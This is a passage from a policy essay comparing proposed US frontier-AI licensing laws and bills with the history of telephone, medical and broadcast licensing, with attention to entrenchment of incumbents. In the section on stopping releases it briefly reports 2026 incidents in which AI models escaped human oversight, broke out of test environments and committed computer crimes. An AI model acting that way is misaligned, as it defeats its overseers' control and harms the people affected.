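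The administration says that the process is voluntary and that the order lets companies share models with advanced hacking abilities so the government can protect critical infrastructure before criminals get similar tools. OpenAI also said it ran the limited preview at the government's request. The export controls were a separate measure, imposed on national security grounds, and even the Center for American Progress says they may have been legitimate.

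The two cases differ under Friedman's definition of a license. After June 12 Anthropic could not lawfully offer its models to foreign nationals until the Commerce Department agreed, so in effect it needed a license. No known rule stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 on the day it had planned. It held back because the government asked, and the order of events suggests that fear of similar treatment played a part. "De facto licensing" fairly describes OpenAI's position as long as the threat remains believable. But the Center for American Progress goes too far when it says the export controls contradicted the June order, because the government had not given up the power to impose them in section 3(c).

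The think tank also worries that a president could give his own party early access to a model, or delay a company while clearing a competitor in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank has no evidence that either has happened. But when the administration issued the June 12 order, it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to designate a supply chain risk. The timing raises the same suspicion of retaliation as the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses.

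In late September the White House announced another executive order and an industry accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In December the six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors and form internal monitoring teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

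### States ask for disclosure

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and none of the laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's own written account of how it assesses and controls dangerous capabilities.

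California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to register and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. The Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. From 2028 it requires yearly independent audits, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

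The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is roughly the reverse of West Virginia's medical law of 1882, which spared established doctors and burdened newcomers, so the new laws are unlikely to entrench the leading labs directly. They also do not let the state stop a release, and each company largely chooses the standards in its own framework.

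### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

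Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

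*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed bills that were available by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan revised without Obernolte formally signing on, relies on independent organizations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
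- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release, and models would have to meet federal standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the evaluating.

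| Proposal or law | What a developer needs before release | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Participation in testing, with no set passing score | Department of Energy |
| June 2026 order | Nothing on paper | Nobody, though the government may ask for a delay |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No approval, but the government could block a release | Undecided in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, without binding federal standards | Independent organizations |
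| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and compliance with federal standards | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Approval, after outside evaluation | Commerce Department |
| State laws | No permission, only disclosure by large developers | Nobody |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of these that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing system. It keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay every developer. If the government has only a power to block, a developer that hears nothing can go ahead, and the government needs a reason to stop it. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, because a developer cannot skip the tests but the final step is a possible veto.

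Hashim and colleagues still rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three, chiefly because it regulates development most extensively. It would let the Commerce Department's AI standards center limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research, a requirement that might amount to a ban on fully automated research. These powers go much further than the development license that Anderljung and colleagues described. Most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

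### The case for stopping a release

Supporters of these powers think some harms are too large to punish afterward. A fine cannot recover a stolen model or undo an epidemic started with a model's help, and a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations (ARI, 2026) cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and in some cases committed computer crimes. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards, but did not specifically ask for licensing.

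Those incidents support oversight better than they support a deployment license, because some of them involved models that no company had released, and a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023, and it is the best argument for the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use. Jacobs made a similar point in her office's announcement of the bill, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), where she objected that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

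### The market critics

Londoño expects any agency that approves models to reward influential companies and punish those out of political favor. He also thinks this danger is greater for AI than for drugs, because a model produces speech. Yet he considers the White House's informal system worse in some ways than a formal one like the Food and Drug Administration's. A formal regulator must work within a law, give public reasons tied to specific risks and allow appeals, and Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

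His position is not entirely consistent, because he accuses the FDA of adding drug reviews for political reasons but relies on the same kind of process to guarantee fairness. He is right, though, that a published standard and an appeal make abuse easier to see. He ends by asking Congress for a law limited to significant risks. The Center for American Progress wants much the same safeguards. After the summer of 2026, people who disagreed about whether to regulate AI could agree that the process should not be secret.

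### Lobbying and entrenchment

Critics of corporate influence worry instead that the companies will write the rules, whatever form they take. There is good evidence that companies try. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In interviews by Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), 17 AI policy experts most often named agenda-setting as the way companies could capture regulation. One of Reuters' sources on the Senate draft was a lobbyist involved in the talks. Schiff welcomed the largest companies' interest, writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that they were "clamoring for regulation".

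But the companies have asked for different things. Altman wanted a licensing agency in 2023, but three years later OpenAI objected to needing government clearance. While its models were shut off, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a process set by law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). These positions are at least as consistent with a willingness to accept regulation on predictable terms as with a plan to shut out rivals. As with the midwifery laws, the motives of a rule's backers do not show what the rule would do.

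Evidence of entrenchment might show that small developers waited longer for clearance than large ones, or that fewer companies reached the frontier than would have without the rules. Nobody has published such figures for AI, and the federal process is only a few months old.

So far its visible harm has been to two of the leading companies. Anthropic lost sales of its best models for weeks, and OpenAI's broad launch came twelve days late. The 20 approved partners had GPT-5.6 before their competitors did, but twelve days is too short to give them a lasting advantage. This account would not include any newcomers that gave up, as the count of refusals under the Carroll doctrine did not.

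## AI licensing designs tested against the earlier cases

There are no figures yet on how AI rules affect newcomers, so the best guide is how similar rules worked in other industries. Their effect depended on the details of each rule more than on whether it was called a license. The Communications Act of 1934 and Part 68 of the FCC's rules both required clearance from the agency, but it was far easier for an answering machine maker to get clearance under Part 68 than for a company to get it under the 1934 act to build an interstate line.

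Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing from registration by how much judgment an official must exercise before approving an application. They note that the distinction often blurs. Federal pesticide "registration", for example, requires officials to weigh costs and benefits in detail, so it works much like a license. An AI bill could likewise avoid the word "license" and still give an official the power to approve or refuse.

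### Whom the rule covers

Unlike West Virginia's medical law, which spared established doctors, New York's AI law spares small developers, using a revenue threshold of $500 million. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 2% of revenue at the threshold and a larger share below it.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Above New York's line? |
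|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02 percent | Yes |
| $510 million | 2 percent | Yes |
| $20 million | 50 percent | No |

The exemption matters most to the smallest developer, which the cost would probably put out of business. Among the companies the law covers, the one just above the exemption threshold pays about a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the leading company does.

The revenue threshold also discourages developers just below it from growing. If a developer with $499 million in revenue keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it must reach about $549 million before the extra profit covers the $10 million compliance cost. It might prefer to stay below the threshold, or to sell itself to a company that already has a compliance department. Still, $10 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a disclosure law of this kind is unlikely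 to keep anyone out. An approval process that cost $100 million a year would be more likely to do so, because it would take about a fifth of the revenue of a developer just above the threshold.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with rich investors and no customers could build a very capable model and stay below the revenue threshold. Guha and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would license only "dominant" platforms. They point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

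The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes using spending instead to decide which companies to regulate. Its sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan chose a high figure partly to spare startups and to avoid pushing the industry toward fewer companies.

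Many other proposals set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Critics objected that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller developers. If a training run of that size costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $50 million in two years.

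| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |
| 6 | $12.5 million | 8 × 10^26 |

Under a fixed computing threshold, a company spending $12.5 million would, after six years, face rules written for the largest companies. California's legislators answered this objection by adding a second condition, that the computing cost at least $100 million. With both conditions, small developers stay exempt, but the amount of computing a developer can use without being covered grows eightfold in six years. A regulator could adjust the threshold, though it would need the expertise to do this well and the independence to resist companies that wanted it moved.

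Better methods cause problems for either version. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The smaller one, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less training compute than the California bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask which compute a developer should count, for instance when a training run fails and restarts, or when one model generates the data that trains another. A company near the threshold would have good reason to choose the answers that kept it below.

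Companies can also get around a spending threshold by splitting themselves up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any attempt to do this would be obvious. The FCC's experience partly supports them. The agency did discover that Dish controlled two supposedly small bidders, but only after they had won the auction.

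The more serious gap is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this. Of these options, a high spending threshold is probably the best protection against entrenchment, but it exempts small developers even if their models are dangerous.

### Specific harms or a general showing of safety

Part 68 named four harms and set measurable limits to prevent them, while section 214 and the radio acts left officials to decide what served the public. None of the AI bills or laws described earlier requires a developer to show that the public needs another model, so they lack the feature of telephone licensing that protected incumbents most. But the bills differ in how precisely they define "safe".

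As the Cato Institute pointed out in a July 2026 commentary, nobody outside the government knew what made a model safe enough to release or too dangerous.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report by Salvador, proposes a much more orderly process, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded a high threshold.

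1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its schedule and the abilities it expects. The regulator checks the agreed security measures and authorizes training.
2. During training, the regulator lists what this model must satisfy, and the developer plans experiments to meet each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating how the company may release it and which safety measures must continue.

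This is much closer to Part 68 than a bare public-interest test would be. But a telephone maker could read the whole standard before it designed anything, whereas a developer under Salvador's plan would learn the exact requirements only after training had begun. This would be harder for a new company than for an established one, because the new company would never have been through the process. Publishing the requirements for earlier models would help.

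Salvador lists writing a complete set of requirements as one of the plan's five main obstacles. Guha and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate, whereas crash tests work because engineers know how cars collide. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024) adds a statistical reason. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that drug regulators usually know which injuries to look for. They can examine thousands of patients for liver damage, for example, and estimate how often it occurs, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI catastrophes.

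Carpenter therefore suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and models work out in detail what could go wrong, much as officers do in war games. This may reveal dangers that past accidents would not, but a frightening scenario is not evidence of how likely the danger is. He also warns against adopting the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine the world ending.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Detailed rules written too early could soon be out of date, as some of Part 68's were by the 1990s. But the proposal assumes that developers can handle the uncertainty in the meantime. That is reasonable for a company with a large legal department but much less so for its smaller rivals, which is another reason to exempt smaller companies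 at first.

Part 68's distinction between harm to the user and harm to others does apply to AI licensing. The FCC ignored poor sound because buyers could judge it themselves. In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) similarly argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can limit bias and misinformation, so licensing chatbots to prevent them would do more harm than good. Zhang may be too hopeful about misinformation, which can hurt people who never used the chatbot, but this is still a good argument for keeping ordinary faults out of a licensing test. The argument does not apply to a model that helps someone attack a power grid, because the victims are not customers who could switch to another model.

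### Who writes and applies the tests

Practicing dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board and used it against cheaper competitors. The AI bills would give the main role to federal officials or independent organizations, which weakens the comparison, but nearly everyone who understands frontier models well works for a developer or depends on one. Bell had the same advantage in expertise when the FCC wrote Part 68, though publishing the standard limited the harm.

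Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire enough technical staff for licensing. They also fear that a single new agency would duplicate the work of regulators who know their own fields. The FDA, for example, had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Close supervision can also take a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to examine, but qualified examiners are also much scarcer.

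The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) proposes giving the Commerce Department's AI standards center more money and having it test models in partnership with the leading companies, instead of requiring approval. This would avoid a new legal barrier. But regular partners would learn what the government's testers look for, while newcomers outside the partnership would not unless the center published its methods.

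Private testers are the main alternative, but their independence depends on who pays them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. Manufacturers normally pay for those tests too, so a published standard that customers cannot change by switching testers is better protection. AI testers and the committees that write their standards could also benefit from the kind of independent supervision that the Supreme Court required for the dental board.

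### The burden of proof

The Carterfone ruling moved the burden of proof from newcomers to Bell. The MONITOR Act would put that burden on the developer, while the Senate negotiators' draft would put it on the government. The draft's approach is closer to Carterfone and easier on newcomers.

Two differences, however, weaken the telephone case as a precedent for licensing AI. Bell was judging its own competitors, whereas a government agency has no products to protect. Bell could also disconnect a faulty answering machine and usually stop the damage, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. These differences support putting more of the burden on the developer, at least for the gravest harms.

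Carpenter gives another argument for doing so, which is that companies test more when an official with a higher standard than theirs will examine the results. The tests also produce knowledge that the companies would otherwise have little reason to pay for. But a vague burden of proof is almost impossible to meet. A developer can show that a model fails to help with a set of biological weapons tasks, but not that it will never harm anyone.

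Rivals could still abuse either arrangement. Carpenter expects that AI regulation may come to rely on laboratories watching one another, and laboratories are often well placed to notice a danger. But under the Carroll doctrine, broadcasters' warnings apparently only delayed new stations. A regulator could accept a competitor's evidence without giving the competitor a right to a hearing.

### Deadlines and appeals

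MCI waited six years for permission to build one route. A deadline evidently does little to prevent such delays unless missing it has consequences. Congress gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new drug in 1938 and extended the period to 180 days in 1962, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Yet the median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite.

The median review time for standard drug applications had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018, perhaps partly because the FDA accepted less evidence. Even ten months would be very long for AI. A startup spending $20 million a month, with only one model to sell, would spend $200 million during the review, while an established laboratory could keep selling last year's model. The Roanoke television station WRFT was in a position similar to the startup's while it waited to move its antenna.

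If the regulator misses its deadline, the law can either let the model go on sale or reject the application. Letting it go on sale protects newcomers better, because they don't suffer for the regulator's delay, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through. A possible compromise is a short automatic deadline that the agency can extend once, for a stated reason.

Appeals matter for the same reason. The Senate draft would let a developer go to federal court, which the June 2026 order did not. But the Telegraph Herald needed more than four years to get its radio permit through the courts. An appeal that long would be useless to a model's developer, who needs written reasons for the decision and a quick ruling on whether it may sell the model while the case continues.

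### Models already released

Salvador's plan starts with models that a company plans to train, so it would leave existing models alone, much as Part 68 did with Bell's existing equipment. This should protect incumbents much less than grandfathering protected doctors, because a frontier model stays current for far less time than a doctor practices.

This holds only if an old model stays the same. Developers update models constantly, and an update can add abilities or remove safeguards. If every change needed a new license, even fixing a fault would be slow, but if no change did, an incumbent could turn an exempt model into a new product without review. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe some future changes in their first application and then make them without a second approval. Guha and colleagues doubt that this method suits general-purpose models, whose uses are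 much harder to foresee.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid defining a "new model". A large developer would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision likely to increase capability or risk. This works well for disclosure, but the MONITOR Act would still need a definition, because an official who approves a release has to know exactly what the approval covers.

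Rules that apply after release also need enforcement, and regulators have much more influence over a company before they approve its product. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 31 percent of their commitments to do follow-up studies.

### Expiry dates

The earlier cases support an expiry date like the seven-year limit in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because states have seldom stopped licensing an occupation on their own initiative.

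Carpenter thinks AI rules will be easier to reverse than drug rules for a reasonably long time, because AI does not yet have the compliance departments, professions and habits that make a system hard to change. He also argues that regulation can loosen over time. The FDA, for example, now approves many cancer drugs on early signs such as tumor growth, without waiting to see whether patients live longer.

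His argument is a reason to set the date early, before those departments and habits exist. An expiry date can also become a formality, as it did for broadcasting licenses. Congress could better judge whether to renew if the regulator had to publish how long applicants of different sizes had waited and how many had withdrawn.

### Duties on incumbents

In telephony, the rules that most helped newcomers often put duties on the incumbent, such as connecting any registered telephone. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want to apply this tradition to AI. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the first two, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft lead in cloud computing. Some of these companies also make models, so a model developer may depend on a competitor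 for computing.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose several remedies. A nondiscrimination duty would make a cloud company rent computing to rival developers on the same terms as to its own. Like the break-up of Bell, structural separation would go further, by barring a company from both renting out computing and developing AI. Interoperability rules would help products from different companies work together. The two prefer such rules to antitrust suits, which come after the damage is done. They also reject the view that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry's layers are fairly stable.

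The comparison with Bell is good but incomplete. A long-distance company in 1974 usually had only one local network to deal with, while an AI developer can choose among at least three large cloud companies. Incumbents have also been less secure at the model layer than at the lower layers. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the small Chinese company DeepSeek matched or exceeded American models with a fraction of the resources.

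Telephone history also suggests that simple duties, such as number portability, work best. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a right to move stored conversations and settings to another company's assistant. A limit on how much computing one company may own, modeled on the FCC's spectrum cap, would make less sense because the supply of computing, unlike that of spectrum, can grow as companies build more data centers.

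Access duties can conflict with safety. A rule that made developers serve every customer equally would have prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos only to selected organizations. The rule would therefore need an exception for cases where access is dangerous, but an incumbent could use that exception to shut out rivals, as Bell did by citing the safety of its network. An outside body would have to decide when the exception applied.

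| Design choice | Earlier case | AI proposals | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | West Virginia spared established doctors | Lines based on revenue, spending or compute | Yes, in reverse, but a dangerous small developer may escape |
| What to show | Part 68's four harms | From no published standard to a list for each model | Partly, because AI harms are harder to measure |
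| Who tests | Dentists judged their competitors | Federal officials or outside organizations | Partly, because developers have most of the expertise |
| Burden of proof | Bell had to show harm after Carterfone | On the developer or on the government | Weakly, because some AI harm is irreversible |
| Deadlines | MCI's six years | Little agreement | Yes, and delay matters more because models age quickly |
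| Existing products | Part 68 exempted old equipment | Mostly unsettled | Yes, if updates do not escape review |
| Expiry | Section 214 had none | Seven years in one bill | Yes |
| Incumbents' duties | Connection and number portability | Equal access to computing | Partly, because there is no single network |

### The antitrust waiver

The largest developers could also adopt safety rules among themselves, but competitors who agree to limit what they sell may break antitrust law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

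On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will probably need better evidence than these statements, because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even useful conversations between the companies.

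The case for a waiver is strongest where companies share information about a flaw or a new method of attack, because customers lose nothing when one laboratory warns another. But if companies agree to delay new models, customers wait longer for better products, and each company no longer has to worry about being overtaken by the others. Lorica accepts short delays for safety testing but says coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition.

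Regulators used the Willis-Graham Act's antitrust exemption to approve nearly every telephone merger that came before them, which makes it a discouraging precedent for AI. An antitrust waiver for AI would be safer if it listed the permitted subjects, excluded prices and release dates, required records and expired after a few years.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share information about flaws, but it would reassure them much less if they wanted to slow down together. If Congress thinks a delay is necessary, it can require one by law, and the companies then don't have to agree on anything. In this one respect, a public licensing rule may be better for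 competition than voluntary cooperation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The cost of training is already a much higher barrier to frontier developers than any license fee. *Certified Safe* reported that the most expensive training run cost about $600,000 in 2017 and that the leading models of 2024 cost more than $100 million each, and it projected that a single run would cost $1 billion by 2027. A license adds little to that barrier, which weakens the fear that licensing would entrench incumbents. High training costs also make licensing easier to run, as Carpenter notes, because the regulator has only a few companies to watch. If training becomes cheap, the license could become the main barrier to newcomers, while there would be too many developers for the regulator to supervise.

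Regulation itself can also impose high costs. One study that Guha and colleagues cite put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, including the trials the FDA requires. They conclude that heavy licensing could leave AI to a few large companies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, adds that such licensing could obstruct useful safety research by groups with less money.

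AI can hurt people who never chose to use it, which makes the case for licensing stronger than it was for barbers or florists. Friedman's certificates protect a customer who reads them, but not a patient whose hospital someone attacks with a model's help. In 2024 Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the risk of someone starting a pandemic, because Wikipedia gave similar pointers. That comparison is now old, and Anthropic has since withheld a model because of its ability to hack. But they were right to ask how much danger models add, because a license is worthwhile only if it reduces a danger that other tools and laboratories would not create anyway.

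The weakness of current tests is a reason to require testing rather than approval. When an examiner cannot measure safety, a license depends on judgment, which let the old radio commission favor established stations. But nobody will learn to measure these dangers without access to the models. Carpenter suggests that regulators could use registration and reporting to learn which tests work before they rely on a veto. He acknowledges that a catastrophe may come first.

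A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are easy to copy. The risk of theft is a stronger reason to require security before training than to license release, because a thief would ignore the license. Once an open model is released, anyone can copy its weights, so a review before release is more valuable and a review afterward is nearly useless.

Foreign developers may ignore an American license. Customs officers could stop an unregistered telephone at the border, but a model can be downloaded from abroad. Guha and colleagues expect evasion to be common, and Carpenter thinks having matching rules across countries would matter more for AI than for drugs. Foreign competition reduces the safety benefit of a license, since the same danger can come from abroad. It also limits American incumbents' gains, as long as customers may lawfully use foreign models. If the law forbade that,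 the license would protect incumbents from imports as well as from newcomers at home.
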